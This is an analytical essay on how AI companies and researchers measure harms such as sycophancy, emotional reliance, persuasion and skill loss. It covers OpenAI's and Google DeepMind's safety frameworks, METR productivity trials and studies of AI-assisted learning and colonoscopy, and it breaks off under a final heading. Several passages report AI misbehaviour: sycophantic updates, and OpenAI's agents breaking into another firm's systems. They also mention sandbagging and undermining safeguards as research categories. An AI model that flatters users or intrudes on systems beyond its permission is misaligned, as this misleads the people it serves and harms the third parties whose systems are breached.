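Users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that sycophancy had not risen in internal tests. OpenAI was again making the model friendlier in response to user feedback, but this time it had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against that feedback.

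OpenAI took longer to make emotional reliance part of its safety review before launch, doing so in November 2025 with GPT-5.1. When it launched the version of GPT-5 that preceded the October 2025 update, it did not yet have the test on which that version scored about 50%, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The test consists of hard cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the score does not mean that half of ordinary replies were at fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding version of the test, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and testers check every reply.

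| Model | Sycophancy score in its system card | Replies that complied with the policy on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.052 | 50.7%, tested after launch |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | None | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | None | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol update, August 2026 | None | 96.1%, with simulated users |

The percentages come from tests that changed over time, so they do not form a trend. The middle column is more informative because it shows that neither OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026) has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but those cards do not report any results. Readers also learn little about the tests that do appear. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card had "vanishingly little detail" about what its benchmarks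 measured.

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is the closest parallel to April 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI launched anyway because its experiments with real users had found no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate the disagreement between the two sets of results. This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025, since the experiments looked for harm and not just popularity. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI gives no sample size with the result, so readers can't tell how large an increase the experiments might have missed.

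OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it held back any launch over sycophancy or emotional reliance. This is only weak evidence that it never did, because the company publishes system cards for models it releases, so a rejected candidate would not get one. It has set tests for other behaviour that a model must pass before wider use. In 2026, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment evaluations before staff could widely use it as a coding agent, because of the model's hacking ability and an incident in which the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems.

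### A fault that one reply could show

Users caught the April update within days because a single reply was enough to reveal the fault. They did not need a comparison group to see that a chatbot should not congratulate a person for stopping their medication. They also remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, so they noticed the sudden change. They might not have noticed the same amount of flattery if it had built up over ten small updates. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which were already in general use, sided with people in the wrong about half the time.

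If an update had instead made each user slightly slower to apologise, most users would not yet have had a quarrel after two days, and nobody would have had a screenshot to post. The A/B test would probably have shown higher ratings. The emotional-reliance tests that OpenAI added later grade only the model's replies, so they might also have missed the change. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would not have known which one to withdraw.

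## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: tracking only risks that can be measured

On 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers it would test for before a launch. The first version appeared in December 2023. The framework deals with "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

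Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the company can measure it. This rule can make a lack of evidence permanent. If no test for a risk exists, OpenAI doesn't track the risk, so nobody has to develop a test.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model (one of its most advanced) and reports the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for a slower investigation by experts, and it judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability for any tracked risk. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. The group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI sets no such levels for risks it doesn't track, so those risks can't stop a launch through this process.

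### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm. |
| Measurable | OpenAI can develop or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm. |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would reach the threshold for severe harm. |
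| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it. |

Three areas qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

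OpenAI plans to replace version 2 but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting the document because of its new models' hacking ability and the incident in which its agents broke into another firm's systems. OpenAI did not mention slow harms to users. In November's GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI still rated its models on the same three areas.

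### A small loss of reasoning skill

Suppose a billion people use chatbots for five years, and their average score on a reasoning test is 0.05 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. No study has found this, but people worry about this kind of harm, and it is a useful test case for OpenAI's criteria.

The causal pathway is plausible, since people who let a chatbot work through their problems get less practice. The harm might also be severe, through economic damage rather than deaths. Spread over a billion users and five years, $200 billion of damage is $40 per user per year, which someone earning $10,000 a year would lose if her pay fell by 0.4%. OpenAI's definition does not require the damage to come from one event or to happen quickly, so a loss that hardly anyone notices could count as severe. An economist would still have to show that the lower test scores reduce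 earnings by that much.

"Net new" fits this example awkwardly because OpenAI wrote the definition with an attacker in mind, and the example has none. Calculators and search engines may also have weakened some skills before 2021. But the definition refers to an outcome's scale, and the example concerns an additional decline that the older tools did not cause, so OpenAI could reasonably accept it as net new.

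The requirement that the harm be measurable is harder to meet. OpenAI's tests measure what a model can do, but this decline happens in users and depends on how they use the model. If one student asks a chatbot to check her proof and another asks it to write his, no score for the model's ability will distinguish the two cases.

OpenAI already defines one capability by its effect on people. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. The company could similarly compare how well people reason unaided after a long period with or without a chatbot. The main obstacle is that a loss of skill could take years to develop, whereas a novice may benefit from a model's help within days. OpenAI could instead use a proxy, such as how often a model gives a full solution when a hint would do, but someone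 would first have to show that this predicts a loss of skill.

The harm fails the last criterion most clearly. A five-year decline isn't immediate, and it is probably reversible, since adults can practise again and schools can change how they teach. It would stretch the criterion's wording to call the decline irreversible because retraining a billion people isn't feasible, or because nobody would be left to teach a generation that never learned the skill, and OpenAI could reasonably reject either argument.

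However, people can remedy a harm only after somebody detects it. A decline of 0.05 standard deviations is too small for people to notice in themselves, and most trials would not detect it. If OpenAI doesn't track such a decline because people could reverse it, and nobody else looks for it, it may continue for years.

OpenAI applies its criteria with some flexibility. It tracks AI self-improvement because the risk is "potentially irremediable", although it describes the resulting acceleration as hard to track and its consequences as hard to predict. Version 2 also has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Its five entries are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards. None of them covers slow effects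 on users. OpenAI included nuclear and radiological weapons even though it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It could add the loss of reasoning skill on similar grounds and begin to develop a test.

### How persuasion left the framework

The first version of the framework covered persuasion, an effect on users' minds. OpenAI rated each model's persuasiveness as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the definition of Critical, under which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium by April 2025. Version 2 dropped persuasion, even as a research category.

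Under the old rules OpenAI could not release a model rated above Medium, so persuasion was one level away from blocking a release when the company removed the category. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave less priority to risks just as their systems approached them. But OpenAI had less to gain from the removal than this suggests, because Version 2 allows it to release High-level models with adequate safeguards. Its models were also probably some way from the High level for persuasion, which Mowshowitz describes as roughly the ability to change a whole country.

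OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two main reasons for not tracking persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where a picture or video came from. It said it would deal with the rest through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

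OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding it, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Meta had proposed first. He accepts its purpose, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But he objects that persuasion can prevent its own remedy, because persuaded people may not want to undo it.

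Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of "unknown unknowns", a category in version 1 for dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI now expects to revise the framework when it learns of a new danger. That may be adequate for a danger that shows up in testing, but a slow harm could affect users for several years before anyone identifies it. He also misses the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed because it had not used them in its operations. They had let outsiders see a capability rising before it reached a dangerous level.

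Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change. He said OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that it had updated the framework. His point also matters for harms to users, because extra training can change how a model treats people without making it more capable. Version 2 covers a small update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A model that only became more flattering, as GPT-4o did that month, would not meet that condition.

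A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the removal, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He is right about the ambiguity, since a more persuasive model could also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But that research also shows that experimenters can measure persuasion. It is harder to decide how much persuasion is too much, but OpenAI could have kept publishing a score without setting a limit.

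### The case for a high bar

OpenAI argues that a high threshold for severe harm directs attention to the worst risks, and events in August 2026 support this. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

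Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. The break-in at the other firm had contributed to these decisions, but the threshold clearly had practical effects. If OpenAI demanded such measures for every possible harm, it would release very little, or its staff would learn to ignore the alarms.

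OpenAI also tests for some lesser harms outside its preparedness assessment. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, puts mental-health benchmarks in a separate section on health. OpenAI's restrictions on political use and its investigations of misuse are sensible protections against propagandists. They are less useful against a gradual loss of skill, because nobody has broken a rule and there is no one to investigate.

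The greater difference is in how OpenAI treats uncertainty. It paused work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. Nobody can rule out a small loss of reasoning skill either, but under the framework that uncertainty has no consequence. Some difference is justified, because a cyberattack on a power grid could kill people before anyone had time to respond, whereas a company usually has time to study a slow harm before acting on it. But having that time is a reason to start the study. OpenAI uses the same demanding criteria to decide which harms might stop a launch and which it routinely measures, even though measuring a harm is a much smaller step than stopping a launch. OpenAI could separate these decisions by using its Research Categories for harms to users.

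### One incident or a billion small losses

A year after it dropped persuasion, OpenAI listed a closely related risk in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

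The new document has a much lower threshold for harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The $200 billion loss in the example is 200 times that amount, but it comes from a billion people each losing $40 a year rather than from a single incident. Lost pay also may not count as a property loss. A law has to define which events a company must report, and an incident has a date, a place and usually a cause that investigators can trace. But requiring a single incident excludes almost any diffuse harm, however large the total.

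OpenAI's wording leaves a little room for other severe harms, since systemic risk "includes" such incidents. METR has posted a safety framework that defines systemic risks more broadly, as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. A slow decline in a billion people's reasoning might meet that definition, but the framework then concentrates on four kinds of risk, and loss of skill is not one of them.

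OpenAI's document covers the same four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns the "strategic distortion of human behavior", such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is new, and says that monitoring after release, which EU rules also require, may be more suitable than testing before release.

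Monitoring is probably the better way to catch influence operations, because they leave traces in how accounts behave. The novelty of the field is a weaker excuse for dropping persuasion, since OpenAI had written four levels for it in 2023 and rated its models on them until 2025. OpenAI also published its tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

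In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the threshold as a model that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with the model. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

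This definition comes closer to covering slow harms than either of OpenAI's documents does. It refers to expected harm rather than a single incident, so a change that builds up over many conversations could qualify. The loss of reasoning skill still would not qualify, because nobody misuses the model and each person changes only slightly.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. These partly serve the same purpose as the Low and Medium levels that OpenAI had abandoned a year earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new levels but pointed out that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

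Google DeepMind has also developed a new set of manipulation evaluations that includes human participants, a representative told Axios for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Such experiments can show whether a model can change people's beliefs or choices during the study. Finding out whether regular users become easier to mislead, or reason less well on their own, would require a trial or cohort study lasting months or years.

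## Programmers and students: speed now, learning later

Researchers have run randomised trials of both the benefits and the harms of AI in programming and schoolwork. The evaluation group METR began timing programmers with and without AI in early 2025 and still has no reliable figure for how much time AI saves, even though that ought to be easy to measure.

### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

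*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which used AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real jobs they wanted to do on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

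Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The developers recorded their own times, but nobody did the same task twice, so they could not see the difference directly. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

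Earlier studies had found large gains. In one, programmers with AI finished a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that such exercises are artificial and probably resemble the AI's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise even when programmers do no more useful work, for instance if the AI writes wordier code.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now outdated and developers who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned that it did not show AI to be useless elsewhere. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured is of more lasting interest. A manager deciding whether to renew the subscriptions would naturally have asked the developers how much time they saved, and they would have reported a saving when the tools had slowed them down.

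### A trial that developers avoided

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. The table compares METR's February 2026 estimates with the earlier result.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
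| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. METR considers both results unreliable because a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI and refused to take part (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more of them refuse.

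Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If he submits only the seven, the trial will show a saving of 5%, although AI would save him 27.5% over all ten.

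The study also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks he had been randomly assigned to do without AI. Other developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long either had taken. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025 and that its new estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but that the data are very weak evidence of how far off they are.

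A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports the suspicion about withheld tasks. If developers can partly tell which tasks suit AI, those they withheld were probably among the ones where it would have saved the most time. The second trial therefore probably understated the benefit, although the first showed that developers' impressions can exaggerate it.

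### Time saved and value gained

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR doubts that the true gains are that large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR was finding a slowdown in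 its first trial, though among different people.

People can save a great deal of time on their present tasks without producing much more of value, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or code change takes her an hour, so she produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she produces four documents and eight changes. That output would have taken 12 hours without AI, which suggests a gain of 50%. But her old output would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of only 33%.

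If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures. The higher one treats all eight code changes as worth the hour each used to take, but when each took an hour, she chose to write only four. The range widens as AI improves. If a code change once took five hours and now takes one, the two figures are 67% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. A company that asks staff how long their current work would have taken without AI will count that full time for such jobs.

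Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

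METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily choose between these numbers because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

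### More code, but not clearly more software

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, so it would mislead if, for example, firms tended to buy AI just as they were preparing to expand.

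After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The firms completed slightly more jobs and projects, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the smaller rise in completed work to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

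Broader figures show no obvious surge either. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years.

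These figures are weak evidence against a benefit, because they don't isolate the effect of AI or include what consumers gain from free tools. A real gain could also be too small to notice in the national figure. If programmers did 2% of a country's work by value and AI made them 20% more productive, national output per hour would rise by only 0.4%, less than it often varies from year to year.

### What programmers learned in an hour

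A programmer who finishes a job sooner may learn less from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 programmers that was run as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They all knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

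On a 27-point scale, the programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower than those without it. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15% of the total marks. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI finished.

The gap in scores is 0.74 standard deviations, which is a large effect but probably an overestimate. By Lehr's rule, a trial with 26 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. When a trial this small reaches significance, chance has often inflated the measured effect. An earlier pilot with 20 people produced an effect of 1.7 standard deviations, though the researchers changed the task before the main trial.

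The recordings suggest a reason for the loss. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what went wrong, while the median programmer with AI ran into only one. The two groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors in code. Within the AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
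|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

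These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Curious programmers may ask more about concepts and also learn more even without AI, so the table cannot show that asking better questions protects learning.

How much the loss matters is also debatable. A programmer who needs Trio once may never miss what she failed to learn. Shen and Tamkin reply that people must understand code to catch an AI's mistakes, and Chen and Stratton's results give this some support. If review already limits what firms can finish, a generation of programmers who are worse at finding faults could lengthen the delays, though nobody has shown this. Shen and Tamkin tested people only straight after the task, so their trial provides little evidence about skill after a year of work. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

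The assistant Shen and Tamkin studied is also out of date. They expect today's agents, which need less human involvement, to reduce learning further. But better agents may also make fewer of the mistakes that programmers need skill to catch, so losing more skill would not necessarily do more damage.

### Practice scores up, exam scores down

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a much larger trial with school students, run in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

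Some students practised without AI. Others used GPT-4, either through GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or through GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. KQED reports that students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI.

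A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have bought either one and ranked working without AI last. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base did worst, and the other two groups scored about the same. Practice scores were a poor surrogate for learning even with the safer tool, which raised them by 127% but produced no detectable gain on the exam. Students' opinions would not have corrected the mistake. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning, much as METR's developers were about their speed.

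This trial also gives better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's table that the way people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which tool each student got. GPT Base students used the model as a "crutch" during practice, while the hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. The sensible response for a school is to choose a different version, which gives up much less than refusing AI would.

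Well-designed help can even improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Help written by human tutors led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

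All these results cover short periods. The Turkish trial took place within one semester, so it doesn't show whether the students caught up afterwards or fell further behind. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools many studies of university students, found no significant difference in AI's effects between shorter and longer studies. That is mildly reassuring, but a long study can still miss a loss of skill if students have AI during the final test, because the AI can make up for what they haven't learned.

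### When nobody goes without AI

To find out whether AI weakens a skill over several years, researchers need people who have not used AI, and they are becoming hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers warned participants more explicitly, and about 25% still used it. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Recording screens is feasible in a study that lasts an hour but hardly in one that lasts a year.

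Secret use of this kind makes a harm harder to detect. If 35% of the comparison group use AI and suffer the same effect as the group assigned to use it, the measured difference shrinks to 65% of its true size. By Lehr's rule, the trial must include about 2.4 times as many people to detect the effect. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, that raises the number from 6,400 per group to about 15,000. If 90% of the comparison group use AI, the number rises to 640,000 per group.

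Researchers could recruit only people who promise to give up AI and keep the promise, but METR's experience suggests that the heaviest users, who may have the most skill to lose, would refuse. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who study AI's effects on people in fields including biosecurity, education and labour. They report that the everyday use of AI makes it difficult both to decide what a comparison group should be and to keep AI out of it. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of only 110 participants, so most had little statistical power to lose to these problems.

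METR has found a way round the problem in measuring benefits. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, all participants had AI but were randomly assigned different models. They spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back the jobs that suited AI best.

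The same design could miss a harm altogether, because if both models weaken programmers' skills equally, the two groups will score the same on a later test. Companies can therefore keep measuring how much each new model improves on the last long after it has become impractical to measure the models' combined effect on people's skills.

Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts and natural experiments among the remedies. A company that introduces an AI tool one office at a time could test everyone's unaided skills before the rollout starts, and again before the last office gets the tool. It has to arrange the tests in advance, because once the last office has the tool, there is no office without it to compare against. A hospital could do the same with AI for colonoscopy.

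School records are a poor substitute for such a plan. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and how much depends on them, so the researchers could not attribute the gap to AI.

Where almost everyone already uses AI, researchers can still compare versions of a tool, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Base and GPT Tutor. If every student in their study had used AI, the exam would still have shown that GPT Tutor was the better choice, but not whether it left students any worse off than working with pencil and paper.

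## AI-assisted colonoscopy: more polyps found, and the question of lost skill

Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have measured both how much AI helps people and how well the same people work without it. A doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the wall while withdrawing the camera. Growths on the wall are called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over five to ten years, so the doctor removes them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, report that doctors miss 10% to 20% of adenomas. Some are hidden behind folds, and others appear on the screen but nobody notices them.

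Hospitals can buy software that helps doctors notice adenomas that appear on camera, though it cannot find those the camera never passed. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some versions also make a sound. The doctor then decides what the growth is and whether to remove it.

Researchers judge the software mainly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This is a surrogate outcome for preventing bowel cancer, and a hospital can calculate it within months. According to Zhang and colleagues, each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer in their patients after a colonoscopy.

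### Gains in trials, doubts in routine practice

Early randomised trials found large gains in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two of them. In one, with 685 patients, the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not.

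Results from routine practice are less impressive. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried the software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of several percentage points, but the hospital stopped using the software. A pooled analysis of non-randomised studies also found no clear benefit. Doctors in the randomised trials knew when the software was on, so those who believed in it may have searched harder with it on.

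### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

The software mainly finds additional small adenomas, growths that seldom become dangerous soon. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss two trials in people whose stool test had found hidden blood. In both, doctors using the software found more small growths but no more advanced ones, which are the most likely to lead to cancer. In the pooled trials that Zhou cites, however, the share of patients found to have advanced growths rose slightly with the software, from 11.5% to 12.7%.

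The link between adenoma detection and cancer comes from comparing doctors with one another. A doctor who finds adenomas in 45% of her patients is probably thorough in every respect and also finds the large, flat growths that a hastier colleague misses. Software can raise the hastier colleague's rate to 45% by pointing out tiny adenomas, but he may still miss the large, flat growths.

If the 3% rule held for the software, the eight-point increase in the pooled trials would mean about 22% fewer later cancers (1 − 0.97⁸). A computer model published in *BMJ Medicine* predicts a smaller effect. HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk* reports that in this model the software lowers the ten-year risk of bowel cancer from 0.82% to 0.71%, which is a 13% reduction, or 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 people. For people who have a colonoscopy after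 a stool test, the risk falls only from 5.82% to 5.77%. The model also predicts 20% more follow-up colonoscopies, because doctors call patients back sooner after finding adenomas.

Professional bodies that advise on the use of AI-assisted colonoscopy have not treated higher polyp detection as proof of better health. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. Its European counterpart made only a weak recommendation in favour.

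### Detection fell at four Polish centres

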